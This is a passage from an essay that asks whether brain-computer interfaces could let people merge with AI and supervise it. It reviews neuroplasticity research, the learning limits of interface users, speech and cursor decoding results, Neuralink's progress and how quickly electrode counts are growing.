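Psychedelics have recently attracted the most attention as a way to reopen critical periods. Young mice learn to prefer bedding they associate with the company of other mice, but adults mostly stop learning this. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (2023), Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues found that a single dose of MDMA, psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine restored this learning in adults. The effect lasted from about two days for ketamine to at least four weeks for ibogaine,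 and was generally longer for drugs that act longer in people. The result is impressive, but it concerns social learning in mice and doesn't show that the drugs would help a person learn to use a new sense.

Releasing the brakes also carries a risk, because they protect what the brain has already learned. Voss's group found that the auditory cortex of old rats, in which several of the brakes had weakened, changed more readily than that of young adult rats, but the changes faded quickly. An adult who took a drug to learn a brain interface might learn it faster but retain it less well, or lose some precision in an existing skill.

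### Wang's proposal to wait for the implants

Wang told *The Shawn Ryan Show* that he wants to delay having children until interfaces such as Neuralink's start working. *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that he argued the brain is most plastic in the first seven years, gave children born with cataracts as an example, and predicted that an early implant would become "like a part of their brain". He was talking about what children could do with the technology, not specifically about controlling AI. But if he is right, the merger argument's second premise, that people can learn to use these signals, would hold for people who get implants as young children, even if it fails for adults.

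There is a good case that a brain would adapt better to an AI's signals if they began in childhood. Deaf toddlers with cochlear implants learn a whole language through a signal much cruder than natural sound. Deaf children with signing parents learn one by sight, on the usual schedule, which suggests that a young brain will accept an unusual channel if it carries something rich and well organised. Absolute pitch suggests that even children with all their senses can learn some things that adults can't. An adult would also have to fit an AI's signals to ideas formed years earlier, while a child's ideas could form with the help of those signals.

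Most of the data, however, comes from restoring a missing sense. It shows that years without sound or sight do harm, but not that starting early with an extra signal helps. A hearing, sighted 30-year-old has not been deprived in that way. Early implantation has brought deaf children closer to their hearing peers, but nothing in these cohorts suggests that it takes them beyond those peers. A fairer test of Wang's claim would give healthy rat pups the infrared sensors from the adult rat experiments and see whether they learn to do more with them than the adults did.

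An implant in a healthy child would also have to share the brain with inputs that already work. If a deaf child hears with only one ear for the first years of life, the cortex comes to respond more to that ear and less to the other. A strong artificial signal might similarly take over cortex that the child needs for ordinary sight, hearing or speech. The adult rats kept their sense of touch, but that may be partly because the adult brain limits plasticity.

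Nobody knows the right age to implant an interface for exchanging ideas either. For hearing, the outer limit is roughly age seven, and for most deaf children the best time to implant ends much earlier. But an interface for ideas would presumably connect to areas involved in abstract thought, which mature much later than the auditory cortex. If those areas stay plastic into adolescence, implanting a baby could be unnecessary.

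Implanting a brain interface in a young child would be a bigger step than giving a deaf child a cochlear implant. A cochlear implant goes into the inner ear, which is already full-sized at birth, whereas the brain roughly doubles in volume in the first year. Tech Times UK notes that there is no clinical evidence that implanted brain interfaces are safe for this purpose in developing children. Early hardware also becomes outdated quickly. By the time the adolescents in Anderson's study received their second implants, many of their first implants were older models. A child with an early brain implant might need repeated operations to upgrade it, or be left with unsupported electrodes, as Argus II users were.

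Parents already consent to cochlear implants for children too young to have a say. The usual justification is that the child would permanently lose an opportunity by waiting, although some deaf people object that a signing child has nothing that needs fixing. Waiting has no known downside for a healthy child. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", so parents should not close off important choices the child could make as an adult. Wang's reasoning makes this conflict unavoidable, because the implant is supposed to work better in younger children, who are less able to agree to it. Removing the implant later might not undo the decision if the child's brain had developed around it. The first trials would also be hard to approve in the US, where research rules generally bar studies that expose healthy children to more than slight risk with no prospect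 of direct benefit.

Even if all of this went well, it would take a long time. Neuralink plans to enrol about 15 adults with paralysis in its first trial, which should finish in 2031. If surgeons could implant healthy babies as early as 2035, which is very optimistic, the first of them would turn 18 in 2053 and would still need the training and judgement to supervise anything important. AI systems need supervising now, and many forecasters expect them to surpass human experts long before 2053. Other people would have to keep AI under control for the intervening decades, even if the children were meant for the more distant future.

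## What an adult brain can learn through an interface

Children who grew up with implants would reach adulthood too late to supervise the next few generations of AI, so for now the merger proposal depends on adults. Adult brains do adapt to artificial signals, but the way they adapt limits what an AI could usefully send them. In experiments, monkeys learned to use an interface within hours when it required patterns of brain activity they could already produce. They took days to learn new patterns, and some changes did not happen in the time the researchers allowed.

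### Whether brain areas take on new jobs

Many neuroscientists explain dramatic recoveries from injury by cortical reorganisation, in which part of the cortex takes on a new function. After a hand is amputated, for instance, the area that served it might begin to serve the face. If adult brains could do this freely, they might also be able to devote an area to an AI.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that cortical reorganisation does not occur. They accept that brains learn, but they think learning strengthens or weakens existing connections and never gives an area a kind of processing it lacked. By their definition, an area has reorganised only if it receives a new input, processes it in a new way and changes behaviour as a result. They conclude that none of the classic studies convincingly meets all three conditions.

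One of those studies cut a nerve serving part of a monkey's hand. The matching patch of touch cortex then responded to other parts of the hand. Most of this change appeared immediately, too fast for new connections to grow, so signals from those other parts must already have been reaching the patch, too weakly for the researchers to notice.

The usual way of mapping the brain can also create the appearance of a takeover. Researchers label each spot on the cortex with the finger that activates it most. If they numb the index finger and map only the other four, its area is labelled with the neighbouring fingers by default. Makin and Krakauer describe a study that found the same apparent takeover in scans made before the numbing when the index finger was left out of the analysis.

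Changes in the brain's maps may not cause improvements in performance. After small strokes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, monkeys that trained intensively recovered their dexterity in three to four weeks, and the hand's territory on the map grew. Monkeys without training also recovered, in about two months, even though the hand's territory shrank. In monkeys that learned to judge the angle of lines, changes in the primary visual cortex explained less than 10% of the improvement. Later work suggests that most of the improvement in such tasks comes from higher brain areas getting better at using the signals they receive.

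*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed three adults through the loss of an arm, which earlier brain scanning studies had not done. It scanned each of them twice before surgery and again three and six months after, then scanned one at 18 months and another at five years. All three could still feel the missing hand and try to move its fingers. Software trained on the pre-surgery scans to recognise finger movements could also recognise attempts to move the missing fingers. It was right 90% of the time for the person last scanned at 18 months, 89% for the one at six months, and 67% for the one at five years, whose hand had already been hard to control before surgery. The brain area that responded to the lips did not spread into the hand's area.

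Three people is a very small sample, although it took seven years to find them, and Makin is one of the researchers. But the results match scans of 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier. Those scans showed slight signs that the brain's patterns for different fingers had become less distinct, but the changes fell far short of a takeover.

The strongest evidence that the adult cortex can reorganise on a large scale used to come from monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* reports that Pons and colleagues found the entire cortical area for the arm, 10 to 14 millimetres across, had come to respond to the face. Makin and Krakauer reply that signals from the face cross into the arm's pathway in the brainstem. The response disappears if researchers silence the brainstem's relay for the hand, but not if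 they silence the cortex's face area, so the signals must still be reaching the arm area by its usual route through the brainstem.

A better reply may come from patients who had a tendon moved so that a muscle that once bent the elbow could close the hand. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports that the muscle's area in the cortex shifted towards the hand's area over the months in which patients learned the new grip. The shift occurred in adults and accompanied a useful skill, though the paper calls it only an indication because there were so few patients. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review of treatment for facial paralysis, also disputes that such changes are mere side effects, because larger changes accompany worse involuntary movements, but the injury could cause both. Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*,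 defend the idea partly by arguing that training can bring a useless limb back into use. That doesn't settle the matter, because Makin and Krakauer also expect training to work.

Some researchers think preservation and reorganisation can coexist, as Schone's team acknowledges. A patch of cortex might keep its map of the hand while also responding more to something else. On the present evidence, though, Makin and Krakauer seem closer to the truth about the brain's touch and movement areas. If they are right, an interface has to send its signals to an area that can already do the processing required, as cochlear implants do. It is much harder to say which area could already process the internal workings of an AI.

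### Why old patterns are easy and new ones are hard

Learning to control a device is a cleaner test because researchers decide exactly which brain activity controls it. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two monkeys steer a cursor to targets on a screen using 85 to 91 signals recorded from the motor cortex. Each signal came from one electrode and can be thought of as one neuron.

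Because neurons are connected, their activity doesn't vary independently. Some tend to fire together, and others quieten when their neighbours fire. About ten numbers were enough to describe most of this joint activity, and the researchers called the resulting set of natural patterns the intrinsic manifold.

At the start of each day, they measured these patterns and set up a decoder that the monkey could use easily. Apart from some smoothing, the decoder set the cursor's velocity to *v* = *B*(*Au*), where *u* is the activity of all the neurons. *A* condenses that activity into ten numbers, one for each natural pattern, and *B* converts them into horizontal and vertical speed.

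The researchers then changed one step without warning. When they scrambled *B*, the monkey's natural patterns still controlled the cursor but moved it in different directions. When they scrambled *A*, each neuron contributed to the wrong pattern, and good control required combinations of activity that the monkey didn't normally produce.

The difference is easier to see with two neurons. Suppose they always fire at the same rate as each other, for example both at 10 or both at 30 pulses a second. The table shows how fast the cursor would move right under three decoders, with negative numbers meaning left.

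| Rates of the two neurons | Original: average minus 20 | Reversed: 20 minus average | New pattern needed: first minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 30 and 10 (not yet available) | 0 | 0 | +20 |

With the reversed decoder, the monkey only has to swap two familiar patterns. With the last decoder, none of its familiar patterns will move the cursor, so it has to learn to raise one neuron's rate while lowering the other's. The real experiment was less extreme, because the monkeys kept some control under both kinds of change.

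In the 42 sessions when the natural patterns still worked, they regained good control before the session ended, but they improved little in the 54 sessions that required new patterns. When the researchers restored the original decoder, performance dipped briefly if the natural patterns had still worked, as it does when someone has to unlearn a new habit. It did not dip if new patterns had been needed, presumably because there was little to unlearn.

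Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. Both kinds of change hurt performance about equally at first, were about equally far from the original decoder, and required similar adjustments from individual neurons. The monkeys also barely moved their hands in either case. The most likely explanation is therefore that one kind of change required neurons to fire together in new patterns. Sadtler told the US National Institutes of Health that the task was like using a computer mouse that someone has turned upside down in your hand, except the mouse is inside the brain.

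People can make at least the easier kind of adjustment. In Sakellaridi (2019), a paralysed person moved a cursor using neurons in the anterior intraparietal area, which is involved in grasping, and learned to adjust those neurons' activity after the decoder changed. Such an adjustment can be as simple as aiming to the left of a target when the cursor keeps drifting right.

### What several days of practice can add

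The 2014 experiment tested only a few hours of learning at a time, and its researchers suspected that new activity patterns might take several days to develop. Emily Oby and colleagues later found that monkeys using a brain-computer interface began to produce new patterns "over several days" and controlled the cursor with them, according to their summary quoted in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019). The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* says their experiment established that the new patterns caused the new skill.

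The limit found in 2014 is therefore at least partly a limit on learning speed. Human evidence suggests the same but is less precise. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) found that people's overall patterns of brain activity changed as they learned to operate an interface. Each scalp sensor in the study picked up the combined activity of a great many neurons, so these patterns are not the same kind as those recorded in the monkeys.

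Practice can also make people much faster at using patterns they probably already have. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man, known as T18, who typed by trying to make 30 different finger movements. Over repeated sessions, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same and its basic design did not change, so most of the improvement seems to have come from him. With enough practice, the brain's pattern for controlling a device also becomes stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference from other learning, as Ganguly and Carmena (2009) found in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*.

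The order of the patterns is harder to change. Aaron Batista and Byron Yu, who helped lead the 2014 study, worked with colleagues to test whether monkeys could produce a natural sequence of neural activity in reverse. If the neurons normally pass through patterns P, Q and R on the way to a movement, the monkey had to produce R, Q and then P. Pecchia reports in *The one-way paths of neural population activity* that the monkeys could not do it, even with a reward and a display that showed how their activity needed to change. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) compares the sequences to a roller coaster, which can't easily go backwards or leave its rails.

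This limit, too, may only be on how fast the brain can learn. Yu told Pecchia that the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours, and Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes only that they "cannot change rapidly". Days of practice helped monkeys form new patterns, but nobody has yet given them days of practice on sequences.

In all these experiments, the brain has to produce the activity itself. They give direct evidence about how a person could control an AI, but only indirect evidence about how a person could understand one, because electrodes that write to the brain can force neurons into unusual patterns, and the person then has to learn what those patterns mean.

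### Learning a code for where the hand is

Adult monkeys can learn to interpret an unfamiliar pattern of brain stimulation if it is paired with a familiar sense that conveys the same information. In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (2014), Dadarlat and colleagues stimulated monkeys' brains through several electrodes, continuously varying the pulses to indicate where the monkey's hand was relative to an unseen target.

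The monkeys first learned to reach using a visual display. The researchers then added the stimulation, so that both signals carried matching information (University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *Learning to integrate sensory signals*). Eventually the monkeys could reach accurately in a dark room using the stimulation alone, but they reached most efficiently with both signals (UCSF's *Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs within Reach*, 2014).

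The monkeys also combined sight and stimulation optimally, giving more weight to whichever was more reliable. Suppose sight alone gives a typical error of three centimetres, stimulation alone gives four, and the errors are unrelated. The best estimate weights each signal by one over the square of its error, which gives sight 64% of the weight and stimulation 36%. The typical error then falls to √(9 × 16 / 25) = 2.4 centimetres. Brains combine natural senses in much the same way, so the monkeys were using the artificial signal much as they would a natural one.

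This is one of the better results for merger, but it depended on the monkeys being able to see what the code meant.

The code probably can't be completely arbitrary either. In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback* (2023), Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues trained mice to control a virtual cursor with neurons in the motor cortex while light pulses stimulated their touch cortex as feedback. The mice learned only when the stimulation moved smoothly from each patch of cortex to the next. This setup both reads from the brain and writes to it, as a merger would. The infrared rats coped with sensors that didn't match the cortex's map, but they had only four sensors.

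The choice of brain area may matter just as much. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes owl monkeys that learned to tell apart four patterns of stimulation in the touch cortex and used them to find which of two doors hid food. In one control experiment, stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex, a higher area that combines several senses, did not work as a signal. Detecting a signal is also evidently much easier than learning what it means. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* notes that animals can detect a single electrical pulse and remain sensitive to stimulation for years, but that most studies of artificial sensation need gradual training before the animal can use the stimulation.

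### Extra thumbs and borrowed nerves

A prosthetic hand can use the nerves and brain areas that served the missing hand, but an extra limb has none of its own. Wearers of the Third Thumb, a robotic finger made by Dani Clode Design that sits beside the little finger, therefore control it with their toes. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* reports that pressing with one big toe moves the thumb sideways and pressing with the other bends it.

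The design suits quick learning. The thumb moves in proportion to toe pressure, as *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control* describes, so the wearer can tell roughly where the thumb is from the feeling in a toe. But people also use their toes to walk and balance, which they can't easily do while controlling the thumb.

Dominijanni and colleagues argued in 2021 that every extra limb has this problem, because its control signals must come from something the body already uses. Makin and Krakauer draw on their work and warn that such devices may offer less than engineers hoped and need extensive training.

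A brain implant would free the toes, but it might not solve the problem, because the neurons it recorded from would already serve other functions. Sadtler's monkeys could control a cursor without moving their hands, so the same neurons can serve a device for a while, but the monkeys didn't have to do anything else with their hands at the time. To use an extra limb and both natural arms together, a person would need patterns of neural activity that move one without disturbing the others. Those might be new patterns that take days or longer to learn.

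Other results are more hopeful. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb*, a few minutes of practice with a different robotic thumb changed the signals that people's brains sent to their hand and forearm muscles when they imagined grasping something. This shows that the brain adjusts quickly to the device, but not that anyone could control it independently. The infrared rats also kept their sense of touch, so borrowing doesn't always cause an obvious loss.

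It is less clear that an addition comes to feel like part of the person. *Bodily ownership of an independent supernumerary limb* points out that in earlier studies people controlled the extra limbs with limbs they already had, so it was unknown whether anyone could feel ownership of an independent one. Makin and Krakauer describe scans of London litter pickers, who use a gripping tool every day. Their brains distinguished the tool from a hand more sharply than novices' did. The scans measured responses to videos and may have missed changes in the areas that control movement. Even so, they suggest that people can become expert with something and still treat it as separate, which counts against Musk's expectation that an AI's conclusions would come to feel like one's own thoughts, at least as a natural result of practice.

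### Which AI signals an adult might learn

Nobody has tried to teach an adult to understand an advanced AI through electrodes, so any claim about whether it would work is an inference from experiments on cursor control, reaching and touch.

An adult could probably learn a simple signal within hours or days if it stood for something they could already perceive or do. For example, stronger pulses might mean that an AI is less confident in its answer, and the person might stop the AI by trying to clench a fist. These signals would be useful for supervision, but a light on a screen and a button can do the same job without surgery.

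A continuous report on 20 different aspects of an AI's behaviour would be much harder to learn. Weeks or months of training seems a reasonable guess, given how long cochlear implant users take, and the code would need a consistent structure. The person would also need trustworthy feedback during training. Dadarlat's monkeys could check the stimulation against what they saw, but a person can't look inside an AI to check whether a signal about its intentions is true, so researchers would have to measure those intentions in some other way. If the AI supplied the correct answers during training, the person would learn to agree with it rather than to detect when it lies.

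An adult may be unable to learn an AI's raw internal activity, sent to the brain as thousands of changing numbers. It would correspond to nothing the person already knew, and the brain may have no area suited to processing it. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that thinking works like cursor control, with existing patterns of brain activity being enough to combine familiar ideas in new ways but not to form a fundamentally new idea, which requires new patterns. But the areas involved in abstract thought could be more flexible than those for touch and movement, and nobody has tested whether years of practice would help.

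Adults can learn new concepts. A student can go from knowing no calculus to using it comfortably in about a year, through words, diagrams and many exercises. An advocate of merger could argue that people would learn an AI's concepts in the same way, but no experiment has yet shown that electrodes would make that kind of learning faster.

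## What brain interfaces can read, and how fast the hardware is improving

Engineers have become much better at reading from the brain in the past five years. In 2021 the fastest interface let a paralysed person write 18 words a minute. In October 2026 Neuralink reported 75, about twice the speed of typing on a phone and half the speed of conversation. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak. It would not yet help a healthy person, because these devices read attempts to move or speak, which a healthy body can already carry out.

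Much of the gain came from better software and from people finding easier ways to use their implants. The number of electrodes has grown slowly, and some supporters of merger think it needs to grow several hundred thousand times over.

### From spikes to words

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode in the cortex picks up spikes from the few cells nearest its tip. A cursor decoder uses counts of these spikes, as in the monkey experiments. The person first imagines moving towards targets on a screen, while the software learns which electrodes pick up more spikes for each direction.

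Decoding speech takes more steps. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by a man known as T15. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and few people can understand his speech. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the mouth and voice. The system samples each electrode 30,000 times a second and, every 20 milliseconds, reduces its samples to two numbers, the count of spikes and the strength of the signal. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that he is trying to say each of the 39 sounds of American English. Language models then search for the most likely sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

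Suppose the network gives a 55% chance that a word began with "g" and a 45% chance that it began with "c", and the rest of the word is clearly "oat". If the sentence so far is "I put on my", a language model might rate "coat" as 50 times more likely than "goat". Multiplying the network's odds by the language model's makes "coat" about 40 times more likely overall, so the system prints "coat" even though the brain signal slightly favoured "goat".

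Part of the text on the screen therefore comes from the statistics of English. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) reprocessed their recordings with a better language model, which cut the share of wrong words from 23.8% to 17.4% with no new information from the brain. This works well for ordinary sentences but would presumably work less well for a thought that nobody has had before.

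### Results since 2021

A man with a spinal cord injury set the 2021 record by imagining that he was writing with a pen. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, he wrote 90 characters a minute, which the decoder identified with 94% accuracy before autocorrection and over 99% after. Earlier users had picked letters with a cursor and managed about eight words a minute.

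Willett's team switched to speech. Their participant, a woman with ALS, reached 62 words a minute, but nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues largely fixed the errors in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), which covers T15's first eight months with his implant. On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, the system recognised 99.6% of words from a vocabulary of 50. It later reached 97.5% accuracy with the full vocabulary at 32 words a minute, making it more accurate than typical smartphone dictation.

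By 2026 T15 was averaging 56 words a minute with the same electrodes. He had started mouthing words silently instead of trying to voice them, which he found less tiring. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the system got over 99% of words right when he tried to voice them and 96.5% when he mouthed them. It was less accurate in everyday conversation, where he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right.

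Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one person with ALS in the first week of use. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives an error rate of 5.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It notes that Neuralink has not published a full paper or explained what the person was asked to say. The plan is to enrol about six people in the study.

Typing is slower but very accurate. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) tested two people who tried to move their fingers as if typing. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster one reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

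The table compares these results with the rates for healthy people given in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Year | Method | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Imagined handwriting | 18 | – |
| 2023 | Attempted speech (Willett and colleagues) | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | Attempted speech (Card and colleagues) | 32 | 2.5% |
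| 2026 | Attempted typing | 22 | 1.6% |
| 2026 | Silently mouthed speech, copying test (Card and colleagues) | 50 | 3.5% |
| 2026 | Neuralink's speech trial | 75 | 5.8% |
| | *Healthy person typing on a phone* | 36 | – |
| | *Healthy person talking* | 160 | – |

Even if all 125,000 words were equally likely, 75 words a minute would be only about 21 bits a second, and the true rate is far lower. T15's electrodes deliver 7.7 million samples a second.

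Even a perfect speech decoder would only let people communicate as fast as they can form sentences. To go faster, an interface would have to decode ideas before the person puts them into words, and ideas may not exist in a form that anyone could decode.

### Reading words that people only imagine

Decoding inner speech, the voice many people hear in their heads, is the closest anyone has come to this. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people with implants in the motor cortex. Imagining words produced much the same patterns of activity as trying to say them, but weaker. Three participants imagined whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. It got 14 to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the three tried. All three preferred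 imagining the sentences to trying to say them because it took less effort.

The team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. The decoder picked up rising numbers as two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. But when participants thought freely about something, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase.

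So an implant placed for speech can pick up some private thoughts if they take the form of words. To prevent this, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, using the difference in brain activity between intending to speak and imagining it. They also built a decoder that stays locked until the user imagines a keyword.

This falls short of the telepathy that Bashkansky left OpenAI to build. A person imagining a sentence still has to compress a thought into words, which Musk wants to avoid. The film-quote result may mean that free thought produces only a weak signal in the motor cortex, or that the decoder needed training on that kind of thinking. Electrodes in other brain areas might pick up more.

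### Neuralink at the end of 2026

Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot sews into the motor cortex. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November.

Arbaugh, the first of them, had only 10 to 15% of his electrodes still working after threads pulled out of his brain, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Yet ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on a fan site, reports that he set his personal record of 9.51 bits a second with those electrodes, 133 days after surgery. The best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study had reached 3.7 bits a second.

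These rates come from clicking on squares in a grid. By the usual formula, each correct click on a grid of *N* squares counts as log₂(*N* − 1) bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. On a 30-by-30 grid, 10 bits a second means about one correct click a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that several participants have beaten the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of people using a mouse, including one who passed 10 in his first week. Neuralink measured these rates itself, but the result is plausible, and it means a brain-controlled cursor can now match a hand-controlled one.

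An eye tracker is cheaper than a brain interface and can sometimes do as well. On a grid of small squares, participant T15 managed 2.9 bits a second with his brain-controlled cursor and 0.8 with an eye tracker. With larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits a second compared with 1.7 for the cursor.

In October 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company SpaceX. *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 新智元, describes how it works. The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, such as opening YouTube, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. Neuralink's engineers built this and seven other features in 72 hours at his home.

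The implant turns Kenneth's imagined speech into a command, and he sees the result on his screen like anyone else. Some headlines described this as plugging Grok into a human brain, but it is closer to using a voice assistant without speaking aloud. The August 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that speech implants in general send nothing back to the user through stimulation.

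Linking a brain interface to an AI agent lets the user get more done over a slow channel. Moving a cursor through a task can take dozens of steps, all of which the user has to watch, while an agent needs only one sentence of instruction. This could weaken the case for a faster interface, but it also leaves more of the choices to the AI.

### What more electrodes would buy

More electrodes make decoding more accurate. When Willett's team reanalysed their data using different numbers of electrodes, each doubling cut the error rate by about 43%. If that trend held, using 1,024 electrodes instead of 128 would have lowered the error rate from 23.8% to about 4.4%.

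But T15 had an error rate of 2.5% with only 256 electrodes, when the trend predicts nearly 14%. The comparison is rough, because he is a different person with differently placed electrodes. Still, his result and Arbaugh's record both suggest that better decoding and placement can matter as much as the number of electrodes.

Claims about capacity can also mislead. Paradromics, which is developing a rival implant, says in *Think Fast* that its device transfers over 200 bits a second, more than 20 times Neuralink's early results. In the test, researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from the sheep's brain activity which tones had been played. This is a good measure of how much the hardware can record, but it isn't comparable to Arbaugh's 9.51 bits a second because the sheep weren't trying to express anything. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human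 participant had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

### What stands in the way of larger implants

Every wire pushed into the cortex displaces tissue and can damage cells or blood vessels. Neuralink's threads carry about 16 electrodes each, so 300 million electrodes would take nearly 19 million threads. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an alternative the company has explored, in which surgeons lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. The neurons grow into it and form connections, and the device reads them with a camera or electrodes and writes to them with light. The patent doesn't show that the design works, and two of its inventors left Neuralink to found Science Corporation in 2021.

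Heat is a second problem, because brain tissue tolerates only a degree or two of warming. If each of 300 million electrodes used a millionth of a watt, together they would give off 300 watts, compared with about 20 watts for the whole brain.

An implant also has to send its data out of the head. Neuralink's uses Bluetooth, which carries at most about two million bits a second, so it has to compress what it records. A device with 300 million electrodes would have to send 300 billion bits a second, even if it sent only one bit per electrode each millisecond showing whether a spike had occurred. Even people who favour such a device expect it to need fibre-optic cables through the skull, an outside power supply and perhaps liquid cooling. Few healthy people would accept that, and it is hard to imagine a regulator approving it.

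Surgery is already demanding at today's scale. T15's operation took five hours and left two sockets in his scalp, which his carers connect to a cart of computers each day. Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits under the skin, but a surgeon still has to cut a hole in the skull. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a blood vessel, which leaves room for only about 16 electrodes.

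Engineers have made the most progress on drift. Electrodes shift slightly and cells near them die or change, so a decoder trained one week gets worse the next. In 2023, Willett's participant spent 140 minutes on an average day recording new sentences and waiting for the decoder to retrain. T15's decoder retrains in the background as he talks, and he needs at most 20 practice sentences a day. More than 90% of his electrodes were still picking up spikes after 19 months. Electrodes on the brain's surface can be even steadier. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS used six spoken commands for three months without any retraining, with a median accuracy of 91%. That is a tiny vocabulary, though, and nobody knows whether signals from thousands of threads would stay usable for decades.

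### How fast the numbers are growing

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown at a similar pace. The first participant in the BrainGate trials had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Arbaugh had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years.

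Animal research has moved faster. By 2021, a team led by Jeffrey Demas could use a microscope to record up to a million neurons at once in mice. But the neurons have to carry a gene that makes them glow when active, and the microscope needs a window in the skull. It also takes images too slowly to pick out individual spikes.

Some enthusiasts for brain enhancement argue that today's companies are aiming for far too few connections. A few hundred well-placed electrodes are enough to decode cursor movements or speech, but these enthusiasts think expanding a person's working memory or sharing thoughts directly would take a few hundred million connections. For comparison, about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. Going from 1,024 electrodes to 300 million takes about 18 doublings, which would take well over a century at one doubling every seven years, and 18 years even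 at one a year.

The figure of hundreds of millions is a guess and may be too high. Each optic nerve carries everything one eye sees through only about a million fibres. But even reaching a million connections would take ten more doublings, or around 70 years on the historical trend.

### Merge Labs' alternative

Merge Labs hopes to escape this trend by combining ultrasound and proteins, and appears to be aiming for hundreds of millions of connections or more.

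Ultrasound alone is too coarse to pick out single neurons. It can't easily resolve details smaller than its wavelength, which is about 1.5 millimetres at a frequency of one megahertz, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells. Higher frequencies give finer detail, but the skull absorbs more of the sound and bends what gets through. Resolving a cell body 0.02 millimetres across would take a frequency above 70 megahertz.

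The proteins are meant to help with this. In principle, they could change how a neuron reflects ultrasound when it fires, or make it fire when ultrasound hits it. If only certain neurons carried the protein, even a blurry image would give some information about those neurons. The brain's cells would probably have to make the protein themselves, which would require gene therapy. A molecule released into the tissue would instead spread slowly and in every direction, making it hard to send a signal to the right place at the right moment.

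This is the only one of these companies' plans that attempts the scale that enhancement might need, so it deserves to be taken seriously, but it is also the least proven. By one sceptical guess, it is at least a decade away with a great deal of help from AI, and 30 years away without it.

### Whether it can arrive in time

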